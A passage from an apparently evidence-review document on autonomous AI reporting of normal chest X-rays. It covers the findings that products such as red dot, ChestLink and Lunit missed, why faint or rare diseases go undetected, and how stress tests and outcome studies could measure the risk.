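| Dyer and colleagues, 2021, red dot | 584 | 13 | Two masses, a nodule, a consolidation, nine others | Four critical |
| Dyer and colleagues, 2022, red dot | 751 | 28 | Examples: faint consolidation, 2 mm nodule, curved spine | Not graded |
| Smith and colleagues, 2023, red dot | 930 | 36 | Ten bone changes, nine poor images, 17 others | None clinically significant |
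| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, 2022, ChestLink | 1,701 | 9 | Four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint lung shadows, one small effusion (fluid around a lung) | None critical |
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023, ChestLink | 130 | 10 | A pneumonia, nine minor findings | One critical |
| AuntMinnie, Midlands, 2024, ChestLink | 9,821 | 426 | Not stated | 15 clinically significant |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024, Lunit, stricter threshold | 314 | 60 | A mass, a nodule, a consolidation, suspected old tuberculosis, 56 milder findings | Four urgent, 11 clinically relevant |
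| Plesner and colleagues, 2024, Annalise, 98.0% threshold | 409 | 24 | Include a tumour, a rib fracture, a possibly misplaced catheter | At least three critical |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2024, qXR | 348 | 2 | A cancer, a fullness near the root of the lung | The second had a normal CT scan |
| Storey and colleagues, 2026, Annalise | 12,422 | About 340 | Mostly subtle or overlapping lesions | 31 clinically significant |

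Shadows in the lung are listed most often. Five of the ten rows include a consolidation, a pneumonia or a similar but fainter shadow, and five include a nodule, mass or tumour. No row lists a collapsed lung or a large effusion. Both usually change the image a great deal, so the software has more to detect.

The rate of serious misses seems to depend on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. Chest radiologists read every image in the Dutch study and the first Danish one, and found that 1.3% and 0.8% of the auto-reported X-rays, respectively, had an urgent or critical finding. The rate of clinically significant misses was 0.25% in the trial by Storey and colleagues and 0.15% in the Midlands study. Researchers in those two studies checked for misses only where a written report mentioned an abnormality, so they could not count disease that the report had also missed. Those studies were also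 much larger, while the Dutch rate is based on four misses and the Danish rate on one.

Storey and colleagues started with about 750 X-rays that the software had called normal but the written reports had called abnormal. They attributed 412 of these disagreements to language software misreading the reports. Experts judged 31 of the remaining 340 or so to be clinically significant. The written reports had caught all 31, so the hospitals would have missed these findings if the software had reported alone. At the same rate, software reporting alone would miss about 4,100 such findings a year among England's 8.4 million chest X-rays.

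### Red dot's missed masses

The 2021 study by Dyer and colleagues has the most worrying misses. Red dot auto-reported 584 of 3,887 X-rays (15%), and 13 of those were abnormal. The published error rate of 0.33% is a share of all X-rays processed, and the rate among auto-reported X-rays is 2.2%. Keski-Filppula and colleagues, who compare the study with their own, describe four of the misses as critical: a lung nodule, two lung masses and a consolidation.

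There was one critical miss for every 146 autonomous normal reports. Because there were only four such misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 530 to one in 57.

The missed masses are harder to explain than the missed nodule. Radiologists usually call a round shadow a mass when it is more than 3 cm across. Even in an image shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels, a mass that size would be about ten pixels wide, so loss of detail is unlikely to explain the misses. The masses could still have been hidden behind the heart or diaphragm.

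The radiologists who audited red dot in live use found no nodules or masses among 930 auto-reported X-rays, compared with about five expected at the 2021 rate. The software may have improved, the GP patients may have been healthier, or the radiologists may have missed some, since only one auditor read each X-ray.

The 2022 study by Dyer and colleagues suggests that the red dot software rarely misses obvious disease. Two radiologists read each X-ray independently, and a third settled any disagreement. In all 28 of the software's misses, one of the first two radiologists had also called the X-ray normal. The software auto-reported none of the roughly 1,720 X-rays in which both had recognised an abnormality.

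Some of the 28 hardly matter. One was a 2 mm nodule, and *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* treats any nodule smaller than 6 mm as invisible on an X-ray. But a finding that one radiologist overlooked can still be serious, because an early lung cancer can appear as a faint shadow that only some readers notice.

UK hospitals can no longer buy red dot, according to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), but the results are still evidence of what this kind of software can miss.

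### The Dutch misses at two thresholds

Schalekamp and colleagues tested Lunit's software on 1,670 X-rays at two thresholds. They set the stricter one so that the software flagged 95% of the X-rays with any finding. The other was Lunit's default, which the company designed for detecting abnormalities rather than recognising normal X-rays.

| Most serious finding | X-rays | Missed at the stricter threshold | Missed at the default threshold |
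| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically irrelevant | 332 | 45 (13.6%) | 202 (60.8%) |
| Clinically relevant | 339 | 11 (3.2%) | 81 (23.9%) |
| Urgent | 501 | 4 (0.8%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Critical | 19 | 0 | 0 |

At both thresholds, the more serious a finding was, the less likely the software was to miss it. This is reassuring. It is also compatible with the second Danish study, in which the software's misses were more serious than the radiologists', because software can miss serious findings less often than minor ones but still more often than radiologists do.

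The zeros in the bottom row are weak evidence because there were only 19 critical cases, so the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The critical grade covers emergencies such as a collapsed lung, while lung masses are graded urgent. A vendor could therefore truthfully report no critical misses even if its software had missed a cancer.

Of the four urgent misses at the stricter threshold, only the mass at the root of the left lung was clearly serious. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that the software may have missed the mass because it checks for widening of the central chest only in the upper part. The other three were the harmless lymph node, a small consolidation beside the heart that CT did not confirm, and suspected minor scarring from old tuberculosis.

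The default threshold is unsuitable for autonomous reporting. It raised the number of auto-reported X-rays from 314 to 753, but only 188 of the extra 439 were normal, and 24 had urgent findings.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* lists 18 misses at 92% sensitivity for this study, but no such group of 18 X-rays exists. The reviewers calculated the number from a 92% figure they mistook for sensitivity. At the threshold in question, the software missed 311 abnormal X-rays, as the table shows.

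### The 15 significant misses in the Midlands

The Midlands evaluation is much larger than the Finnish and Danish studies of ChestLink. It included inpatients and outpatients, and clinicians had reported 37,048 of the X-rays as normal. ChestLink auto-reported 9,821. It called 426 X-rays normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the researchers considered 15 of these clinically significant.

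It is unclear whether the 9,821 includes the 426 disagreements. AuntMinnie describes the 9,821 as 26.5% of the X-rays that clinicians called normal, which implies that it doesn't. But the researchers' disagreement rate of 4.3% is 426 divided by 9,821, which suggests that 9,821 is the total. If the disagreements are extra, the total is 10,247 and the disagreement rate is 4.2%. This makes little difference to the rate of clinically significant misses, which is one in 655 autonomous normal reports if the 9,821 includes the disagreements and one in 683 if it doesn't.

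It matters much more what the 15 findings were. AuntMinnie's article does not list them, and no full paper seems to have followed the talk. A hospital should be very reluctant to use ChestLink on similar patients if all 15 were lung masses, but might reasonably go ahead if they were all recent rib fractures. It should ask Oxipit or the Birmingham researchers what the findings were and who graded them.

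The researchers discounted 411 of the 426 disagreements (96%). The Oulu radiologists dismissed a similar share, 94%, and both results have the same weakness.

### Why the same findings recur

Many missed findings are faint because they block few X-rays. A patch of solid tissue *t* centimetres thick blocks more rays than the air-filled lung it replaces, and the extra share is roughly:

1 − e^(−0.15*t*)

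The 0.15 is the approximate difference in absorption per centimetre between solid tissue and lung. By this formula, a mass 3 cm thick blocks about 36% of the rays that would otherwise get through, a 1 cm nodule 14% and a 2 mm nodule 3%. Rays that scatter inside the body reduce the contrast further. Early pneumonia can be faint even when it covers a large area, because it fills only some of the air spaces.

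*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) tested three AI products on suspected lung cancers in X-rays from health screenings. The researchers had scored each lesion for visibility. All three products detected fewer lesions as visibility fell, and detection dropped most sharply between a score of 2 and a score of 1, which marked the faintest lesions. A product's average detection rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects the cancers it is most likely to auto-report as normal.

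Overlapping structures make a faint shadow harder to find. A 1 cm nodule that may stand out in clear lung is harder to see behind a rib, because the rib's edges are much stronger. Ribs and the structures in the centre of the chest hide up to 40% of the lung, according to Jones (2021). A shallow breath, a medical device in front of the lung or poor patient positioning can hide more. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* gives overlapping structures of different densities as a reason readers disagree about lung cancer on chest X-rays.

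The locations of several misses fit this explanation. The Dutch mass was at the root of the lung, where large blood vessels and airways overlap, and the possible consolidation was beside the heart. The pneumonia in the first Danish study was in a lower lobe, according to RSNA. Part of each lower lobe lies behind the dome of the diaphragm, where a frontal view shows it poorly.

A frontal X-ray also does not show depth. In the second Danish study, the catheter may have entered the azygos vein, according to Medical Xpress (2024). This vein arches forward from the spine to the large vein above the heart, so a catheter inside it runs partly towards the viewer and can look short. A side view would show the catheter's course, as well as a collapsed vertebra or a little fluid in the recess at the back of the chest.

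In the study by Schalekamp and colleagues, the radiologists had a side view for 95% of the patients, but Lunit's software analysed only the frontal view. Some of its 60 misses may therefore have been findings that were not visible on the frontal image. They should still count, because a patient whose X-ray was autonomously reported as normal would have gone without the diagnosis.

Some misses are disagreements about a cut-off. Doctors usually call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. A heart 15 cm wide takes up 49% of the width of a 30.5 cm chest. If the patient breathes in less deeply and the chest measures 29.5 cm, the same heart takes up 51%. Radiologists and software can easily disagree about a heart this close to the cut-off, and four of the nine Oulu misses were hearts only slightly over it.

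### Which misses would change treatment

The table gives the usual consequences of missing each kind of finding. They can be quite different for an individual patient.

| Missed finding | What a doctor would usually have done | Likely cost of the miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung | Treated or observed the patient the same day | Can become life-threatening within hours |
| Misplaced catheter | Checked and repositioned it | Drugs may go into the wrong vein |
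| Mass or suspicious nodule | Ordered a CT scan or referred the patient | Months of tumour growth |
| Consolidation | Given antibiotics if the symptoms fitted | Days of untreated infection |
| Small effusion | Looked for a cause | Usually little |
| Slightly enlarged heart | Perhaps ordered a heart ultrasound | Usually little |
| Old fracture or extra rib | Nothing | None |

The LungIMPACT trial, which ran in five NHS trusts, gives some idea of how much time a patient loses when a lung cancer is missed. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes the trial, which tested whether software that moved abnormal X-rays up the reporting list would speed up diagnosis. GPs requested the X-rays, and people still reported all of them. Among 93,326 X-rays, the researchers identified 558 patients with lung cancer. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation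 of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* gives the median waits.

| Software's result | Radiologist's report | Median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 177 days |

Autonomous reporting would most harm patients whose X-rays the software calls normal but a radiologist would have called abnormal. The centre gives no median wait for this group. In the trial, a radiologist's report protected these patients. Without it, they would probably wait about as long as patients in the bottom two rows, which is 68 to 139 days longer than those in the top row.

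This is only a rough guide, because a normal report does not explain the whole delay. Patients with normal X-rays may also have smaller tumours and fewer symptoms. About one in five lung cancers does not show on an X-ray.

How much a tumour grows in that time depends on its doubling time, the number of days it takes to double in volume:

new diameter = old diameter × 2^(days of delay ÷ (3 × doubling time))

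A tumour that is 25 mm wide and doubles in volume every 120 days would be 28 mm wide after 68 days and 33 mm after 139 days. The bigger danger is that it spreads in that time, because surgery can often cure a small lung cancer but rarely one that has reached distant organs. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, more than 65% of lung cancers in 2018 were diagnosed late, at stage 3 or 4.

Missing a small effusion usually does much less harm. The fluid may disappear as an infection clears, and if heart failure is the cause, worsening breathlessness will probably bring the patient back. Keski-Filppula and colleagues are right that a little fluid rarely matters in itself. But fluid on one side only, as in their patient, can occasionally be the first visible sign of cancer, and they had no later scans to rule cancer out.

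They also argue that doctors treat mild pneumonia mainly according to the patient's condition, so missing a faint shadow should make little difference. This is reasonable if the patient has a fever and a GP has already decided to prescribe antibiotics. If the GP is unsure, a normal report could lead them not to prescribe. Doctors also often repeat the X-ray after a pneumonia to check for an underlying tumour, and nobody will arrange that if the report doesn't mention a consolidation.

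A category that sounds harmless can include important findings. The ten bone changes that Smith and colleagues list as chronic are extra ribs, old fractures and dense spots in bone. A dense spot is usually harmless, but in a man with prostate cancer it may mean the cancer has spread.

### The missing outcome data

In most of these studies, the software could not have harmed anyone because it analysed old X-rays or ran silently, and doctors acted on a human report. In red dot's live use, radiologists audited almost all the auto-reported X-rays within a day, so errors had little time to cause harm. The absence of recorded harm is therefore no evidence that patients would be safe without these checks.

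Researchers checked what later happened to very few of the patients. Schalekamp and colleagues describe CT results for urgent misses but not for the 254 X-rays that both the panel and the software classified as normal. Keski-Filppula and colleagues had no follow-up, and Dyer and colleagues say clinical outcomes were beyond the scope of their 2022 study.

A better study would run the software on a past year's X-rays, then check cancer registries, hospital admissions and death records from the 12 months after each X-ray that scored below the threshold. If a patient was diagnosed with cancer, a panel could review the X-ray to judge whether the tumour was visible. Emergency visits in the first week would help identify missed pneumonias and collapsed lungs. LungIMPACT shows that researchers can link X-rays to later cancer diagnoses on this scale.

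Such a study would show GPs how often a patient with an autonomous normal report turns out to have lung cancer. The LungIMPACT figures give a rough minimum. If one in five of the 558 cancers did not show on the X-ray, that is about 112 cancers. Suppose the software automatically reported a third of those patients' X-rays as normal, about the same proportion as for other normal-looking X-rays, and a fifth of all X-rays. About 37 of the 18,700 autonomous normal reports, or one in 500, would then be for patients with lung cancer, even if the software never missed a visible tumour. Radiologists' normal reports also miss cancers that don't show on the X-ray, and a panel that only reread the X-rays would count all 37 reports as correct.

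## Rare diseases and findings the software was never trained on

Software can miss every case of a rare disease and still have excellent overall sensitivity, and most published studies are too small to reveal such a failure. When researchers withheld diseases from training, the software still scored most of them as abnormal, but many of the withheld diseases look like ones it was trained on. The most practical check is to collect X-rays that show rare diseases and count how many the software scores below its threshold for abnormal.

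### Why a rare abnormality can score low

A finding can be on the software's list but have very few examples in the training set. One example is pneumoperitoneum, free air in the abdomen that appears under the diaphragm and often means the patient needs emergency surgery. Training adjusts a network to reduce a penalty averaged over all the X-rays, and a finding that appears in only a few of them hardly affects the average. If the network can't tell X-rays with the finding from a large group of similar ones, the best score to give the whole group under the usual penalty is the fraction that has the finding. If one X-ray in 10,000 has it, that score is 0.0001.

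Developers can make each rare example count *w* times, which changes the best score to:

score = *w* × *f* ÷ (*w* × *f* + 1 − *f*)

Counting each example 100 times raises the score to only 0.01. Counting it 1,000 times raises the score to 0.09, above a threshold of 0.05, but the healthy X-rays in the group get the same score, so they also go to a radiologist. The network needs more examples, or clearer ones, to distinguish the abnormal X-rays from the healthy ones.

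The software can give a low score to an unusual form of a listed finding even if its training set has thousands of examples of that finding. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that a single "lung cancer" label covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and near its edge. The network learns the features that most of the labelled examples share, so a tumour without them may score no higher than healthy lung.

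The software has no score for an abnormality it wasn't trained to detect, so it keeps the X-ray for a radiologist only if some other score rises. Air that leaks into the centre of the chest (pneumomediastinum) can be serious, but the commonly used chest X-ray collections have no label for it (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021, *CheXseen*).

Training can also lower the other scores. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 30 categories, including "normal". If an X-ray's only abnormality was not among the 30, its training labels were all zero. Dong and colleagues warn against treating these X-rays as confirmed normal. But a network trained on them learns to give every listed finding a low score, and the highest-score rule would then report such an X-ray as normal. A rule that also required a high "normal" score might avoid this, because the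 "normal" label was zero too.

### How a good average hides a missed disease

Suppose a disease makes up one in 1,000 abnormal X-rays, and the software misses every case of it but nothing else.

| | Abnormal X-rays | Kept for a radiologist | Missed | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rare disease | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Everything else | 9,990 | 9,990 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 99.9% |

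The second Danish study included 1,231 abnormal X-rays, too few to rule this out. A sample of that size would contain about one case of such a disease on average, with a 29% chance of containing none.

If the software's true overall sensitivity is 99.9%, the diseases it always misses can together make up at most 0.1% of abnormal X-rays. If it is 99%, they could make up 1%, which is enough for ten diseases as common as the one in the table, or a hundred that are each a tenth as common.

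To measure sensitivity for one rare disease, a study needs enough cases of it. For 30 cases of a disease found in one X-ray in 10,000:

X-rays needed = 30 × 10,000 = 300,000

If a disease appears in 1 in 10,000 chest X-rays, a study of 300,000 X-rays would contain 30 cases on average, but about half the time it would have fewer. A study would need about 395,000 X-rays for a 95% chance of at least 30 cases. Even if the software missed none of the 30, its true miss rate for the disease could be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. The trial by Storey and colleagues, with 63,083 X-rays, would contain about six cases, and the Oulu study about one. England's 8.4 million chest X-rays a year would contain about 840.

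### Tuberculosis and COVID-19 as unseen diseases

In *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, Zaid Nabulsi and colleagues at Google tested software on tuberculosis and COVID-19, two diseases absent from its training data. Their network gives each X-ray a single score for normal versus abnormal. They trained it on 250,066 X-rays from hospitals in five Indian cities, after removing all known cases of tuberculosis. The X-rays dated from 2010 to 2018, before COVID-19 existed.

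The researchers took the training labels from the written reports. An X-ray counted as normal if its report matched one of the hospitals' standard normal texts, and as abnormal if the report lacked the usual phrases for a normal study. The network could therefore learn from many kinds of reported abnormality without the researchers having to list them.

The test used two collections of X-rays for tuberculosis and two for COVID-19. Laboratory tests had established which patients had each disease. The numbers of missed cases in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

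| Collection | X-rays | With the disease | AUC | Called normal | Cases missed | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen | 462 | 241 | 0.95 | 199 (43%) | About 24 | 90% |
| Tuberculosis, Maryland | 133 | 53 | 0.97 | 51 (38%) | 1 | 98% |
| COVID-19, first Illinois hospital | 1,819 | 583 | 0.68 | 109 (6%) | 16 | 97% |
| COVID-19, second Illinois hospital | 605 | 290 | 0.65 | 59 (10%) | 26 | 91% |

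The tuberculosis results are good evidence that a network can recognise a disease as abnormal without having been trained on labelled cases of it. Its performance would still be too poor for autonomous reporting, since about one in eight of the normal results in Shenzhen was wrong.

The COVID-19 sensitivities look high mainly because the software called almost every X-ray abnormal, 94% at the first hospital and 90% at the second. Picking the same numbers at random would have given sensitivities of 94% and 90%, hardly lower than the real results. The laboratory test was also a poor guide to whether an X-ray was abnormal, because many people with COVID-19 have a normal chest X-ray, and between a quarter and a third of the patients without COVID-19 had some other abnormality. These two collections therefore give little evidence about whether the software can detect the disease.

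The diseases were also not completely new to the system, because Nabulsi and colleagues set its thresholds on X-rays that included 95 cases of tuberculosis and 65 of COVID-19. A hospital facing a new or very rare disease would have no such cases to set thresholds with.

Tuberculosis and COVID-19 are a mild test of how the software handles unfamiliar diseases, because they resemble findings in the training set. Tuberculosis often causes consolidation, nodules or fluid around a lung, and COVID-19 causes patchy shadows like those of other pneumonias. A network trained to recognise pneumonia has a good chance of scoring them as abnormal. It may do much worse on a rib partly destroyed by a tumour or a swollen thyroid pushing the windpipe aside.

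The same paper also reports a result that is more relevant to unlisted abnormalities. In two general collections, the researchers grouped X-rays with findings outside their predefined list together with X-rays on which the radiologists could not agree about the type of finding. The software flagged 95% of the 377 X-rays in this group from India and 78% of the 58 from the NIH, compared with 98% and 95% of all abnormal X-rays in those collections. In the NIH collection, the group made up 10% of the abnormal X-rays but about 13 of the 30 misses. Some of these X-rays were merely ambiguous, and similar ones may have been in the training set, so the software could miss truly unfamiliar abnormalities more often.

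Even familiar emergencies were scarce in the Indian test collection, whose 7,747 X-rays included two collapsed lungs and six recent fractures. The software did not report either collapsed lung as normal, but with only two cases, its true miss rate for collapsed lungs could still be as high as 78%.

### Withholding diseases on purpose

Shi and colleagues at Stanford removed six diseases from the training data in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, to see how a network would handle them. They trained the network on "no disease" and three common findings: consolidation, fluid around a lung and an enlarged heart. The six withheld categories were collapsed lung, fracture, lung lesion, fluid within the lungs, partial collapse (atelectasis) and less common changes in the lining of the lung.

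For comparison, they trained one version with all the labels. In a second version, they removed the labels for the six diseases but kept the X-rays showing those diseases in the training set. In a third, they removed those X-rays as well. The table gives the AUC for telling disease from no disease on 500 test studies.

| Training data | Test X-rays with only withheld diseases | With only the three trained findings | With both |
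| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All labels and X-rays | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Labels of the six diseases removed | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Labels and X-rays of the six diseases removed | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

Withholding a disease from training did little harm if the patient also had a finding the network had been trained on, because that finding was enough to make the X-ray look abnormal. But when the withheld disease appeared alone, the network trained without X-rays of it ranked a healthy chest as more abnormal than a diseased one 6.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the network trained on all the X-rays.

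Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to misclassify unseen diseases as "no disease". Their figures support a weaker claim, since even the worst version scored a diseased X-ray above a disease-free one nearly 94% of the time. But the figures are not reassuring for autonomous reporting, because AUC averages over all thresholds and the paper doesn't report sensitivity at a strict one, where a few diseased X-rays with very low scores would matter most.

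The middle row of the table may be the most useful. It shows that removing a disease's name did not reduce performance as long as its X-rays stayed in the training set and did not count as "no disease". Red dot's developers, by contrast, treated an X-ray as normal if it had none of their 45 labels. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask how the vendor labelled X-rays with abnormalities outside its list of labels, as well as how long that list is.

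### Poor results on a hidden subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied unusual forms of listed findings. They use the term "hidden stratification" for a subgroup that nobody has labelled separately and on which the software may perform poorly even though its average performance looks good.

Their chest X-ray example is collapsed lung. A radiologist looked through the errors of a network trained on the NIH collection and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, but the overall figure of 0.87 hid the difference. (If all three calculations had used the same comparison X-rays, the overall figure would be about 0.91, so the comparison sets probably differed.)

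The network had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. A patient with a drain is already being treated, but a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain may be in danger, and an autonomous system must not report that patient's X-ray as normal.

In the same paper, a neural network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses.

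Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups, and each has a weakness. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. They can also search the software's errors for a pattern, as with the drains, but this would be difficult in autonomous use because the hospital would know of few errors. A computer can sort the X-rays into clusters of similar images and compare their error rates. This worked quite well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Clustering did not separate the subgroups in bone X-rays.

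Clustering may also fail because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). The features that the computer sorts by may therefore lack the difference that explains the errors. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes CAPRA, a method for the related problem of finding subgroups when hospital records lack the information needed to define them.

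### The 2026 competition and foundation models

The CXR-LT competitions are more recent tests of rare and unlisted findings. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) introduced a task on diseases with no labelled training examples, and the 2026 edition repeated it with test X-rays labelled by radiologists. Teams trained their models on 142,928 X-rays from a Spanish collection.

The organisers ranked teams by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the software ranks the X-rays with a finding near the top. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), the winning team's paper, explains that the organisers averaged this score over the findings, which gives each finding equal weight. Overall sensitivity depends mostly on the common findings, because it weights each X-ray equally.

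On listed findings, the winning team scored 0.73 for common ones, present in more than 10% of X-rays, and 0.47 for rare ones, present in 0.1% to 1%. Part of that drop occurs because average precision tends to fall as a finding gets rarer, even if the network recognises it equally well. For very rare findings, the winning team scored 0.83 and the other five teams scored between 0.04 and 0.38.

The results for very rare findings depend on a handful of images. For air and fluid together around a lung, the six teams' average precision scores were 1.000, 0.167, 0.013, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.003. When only one X-ray has the finding, average precision is 1 divided by that X-ray's place in the team's ranking. The scores are consistent with there being one such X-ray, which the winner ranked first, another team ranked sixth and the other four ranked about 77th or lower. One image isn't enough to conclude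 that the winner has solved the problem of detecting very rare diseases.

The next table shows the winner's results for the six unlisted findings on 384 test X-rays. For each finding, a random ranking would score roughly the share of X-rays that have it.

| Unlisted finding | X-rays with it | Random ranking | Winning team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 273 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
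| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Osteopenia (thin bone) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Infarction (tissue that has lost its blood supply) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The winner did much better than chance on bullae and goitres but was poor on thin bone. At the competition's fixed cut-off, its recall (sensitivity) averaged only 10% over the six findings. The second-placed team ranked the X-rays less well but had a recall of 49%. Much of the winner's problem was therefore that its scores were too low for the cut-off, which is a serious fault in software that reports every low-scoring X-ray as normal.

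These results may overstate the danger because teams had to name the disease. Software that mistook a goitre for a mass would have failed the task but still left the X-ray for a radiologist to read. None of the test X-rays was normal, so the competition did not measure how often the software would confuse an unlisted disease with a healthy chest. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that detecting rare conditions of this kind is still an unsolved problem. The four teams below the top three ranked the X-rays little better than chance.

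The top teams used vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with text. Such a model can compare an image with the word "goitre" even if its training included no labelled examples of goitres. Many are foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Vision-language models could help extend the list of findings to diseases too rare for ordinary training.

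Foundation models are not yet accurate enough to exclude all disease. Harrison.ai, which makes the Annalise software, reports in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that its model answered 82.8% of 1,053 normal-or-abnormal questions correctly, when guessing would get 50%. That is far from the 99% or more that autonomous reporting needs, although the figure is not a sensitivity at a strict threshold and the questions covered other parts of the body as well as the chest. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026) found that rare and small, localised findings were difficult for every foundation model tested on CT scans, which show much more than X-rays.

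### Ways to reduce the risk

Software trained only on normal X-rays would not need a list of abnormalities, but it could miss small ones. In principle, it learns how much healthy chests vary and leaves any image outside that range for a radiologist. On an image 512 pixels wide that covers 40 cm, a 1 cm nodule takes up about 130 of 262,000 pixels, or 0.05%. A different body shape changes far more of the image. Software that measured the overall difference from normal would therefore tend to leave X-rays of unusual but healthy people for a radiologist and auto-report the patient with the nodule.

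A compromise is to train the software to separate normal X-rays from those with any kind of abnormality, as Nabulsi and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues had earlier tested a network of this type on 1,271 X-rays from a hospital in Hyderabad. It could set aside 33% of the normal X-rays without missing any of the 570 abnormal ones. However, 570 is too few to rule out a miss rate of 0.5%, and the researchers chose the threshold using the test results themselves. They also left out 478 X-rays on which three radiologists had not all agreed. Including these lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.92. Training on normal versus abnormal X-rays is still probably the best basic design for detecting unlisted abnormalities, provided the training labels mark them as abnormal.

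Detectors of unusual images could serve as a second check. Shi and colleagues built a simple one from the network's internal features, and it recognised X-rays with a withheld disease with an AUC of about 0.87. However, they trained the detector on 200 labelled studies that included the withheld diseases, so those diseases were not unknown to it. When a disease is rare, false alarms also add a lot of reading for each case found. Suppose 20,000 auto-reported X-rays include two with a rare disease, and a detector catches half of such cases but also flags 10% of the healthy X-rays. Radiologists would have to read about 2,000 extra X-rays to find one case.

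A longer list of findings helps with the diseases added to it, but the software needs training examples of each one, and a collection of a million X-rays would contain only about 100 cases of a disease found in one in 10,000. Each added finding also brings more false alarms. If every finding's score wrongly flagged 1% of healthy X-rays, independently of the others, a list of 85 findings would leave 43% of healthy X-rays for the software to report (0.99⁸⁵), and a list of 125 would leave 28%. The vendor could compensate by raising the score needed to flag an X-ray, but the software would then miss more of the common diseases.

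Hospitals could also exclude patients at high risk of unusual disease, such as those with cancer, a weakened immune system or unexplained coughing of blood. If these patients were 10% of the total but had half of the rare disease cases, excluding them would halve the number of such cases the software misses. It would also reduce the workload saving by about a tenth, or by less if the software rarely scores these patients' X-rays as normal. The hospital's ordering system would have to apply the rule, since the software may not receive the referral. The rule would not protect patients whose referring doctor left out the relevant history or whose disease nobody suspected.

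A stress test, in which researchers deliberately collect difficult or rare cases, can reveal misses before patients are at risk, though it can't prevent them. Sensitivity depends only on X-rays that show disease, so researchers can measure it with 30 cases from hospital archives instead of 300,000 consecutive X-rays. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a set of 1,047 X-rays that radiologists labelled for five conditions important in hospital and intensive care. Each condition was present in 2.6% to 5.2% of the X-rays, or about 27 to 54 cases. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same X-rays, which inflates the results, though they estimated by how much.

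Combining diseases in one test gives a more precise estimate of the average miss rate but can hide a failure on one of them. If the software missed none of 300 cases, ten from each of 30 diseases, its average miss rate for that mix would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any single disease, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

Archive cases may also be easier than those in daily practice. For the NIH part of the 2026 competition, radiologists reviewed 159 X-rays selected from reports and kept the 79 on which they could confirm a finding. The winning team scored 0.51 on those 79 and 0.44 on the Spanish X-rays. The mix of diseases differed between the two sets, but Dong and colleagues also suggest that the selection may have favoured obvious cases.

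A harder and fairer stress test would start from diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or CT scan, then collect the patients' earlier X-rays, including any that radiologists had reported as normal. Experts would then judge which of those X-rays showed the disease. The vendor should run the test at the threshold the hospital intends to use and report results separately for each disease. If several cases of the same disease score near zero, lowering the threshold slightly won't catch them. The vendor would need to retrain the software, and until then the hospital should send the X-rays of patients likely to have that disease to a radiologist.

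## Comparing the software with the radiologists it replaces

Radiologists miss disease too, so the harm from autonomous reporting depends on what a radiologist would have found in the same X-rays. In the first Danish study, ChestLink called one X-ray with a critical finding normal, while the radiologists' reports called 39 such X-rays normal. ChestLink missed fewer mostly because it rarely calls any X-ray normal. Patients would benefit little from this difference, because radiologists would still read 38 of the 39 X-rays they had got wrong.

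### ChestLink against the original reports

Plesner and colleagues collected consecutive back-to-front chest X-rays of 1,529 adults, with a median age of 69, at four hospitals around Copenhagen in January 2020. They ran version 2.6 of ChestLink on the images. Two chest radiologists independently labelled each X-ray as critical, other remarkable, unremarkable (an abnormality that needs no mention) or normal, and a third settled disagreements. The radiologists could consult the patient's history and other scans but did not know the software's result. The researchers then classified the hospitals' original reports by their wording, leaving out 22 that contained too little information to classify.

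| | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal X-rays recognised | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
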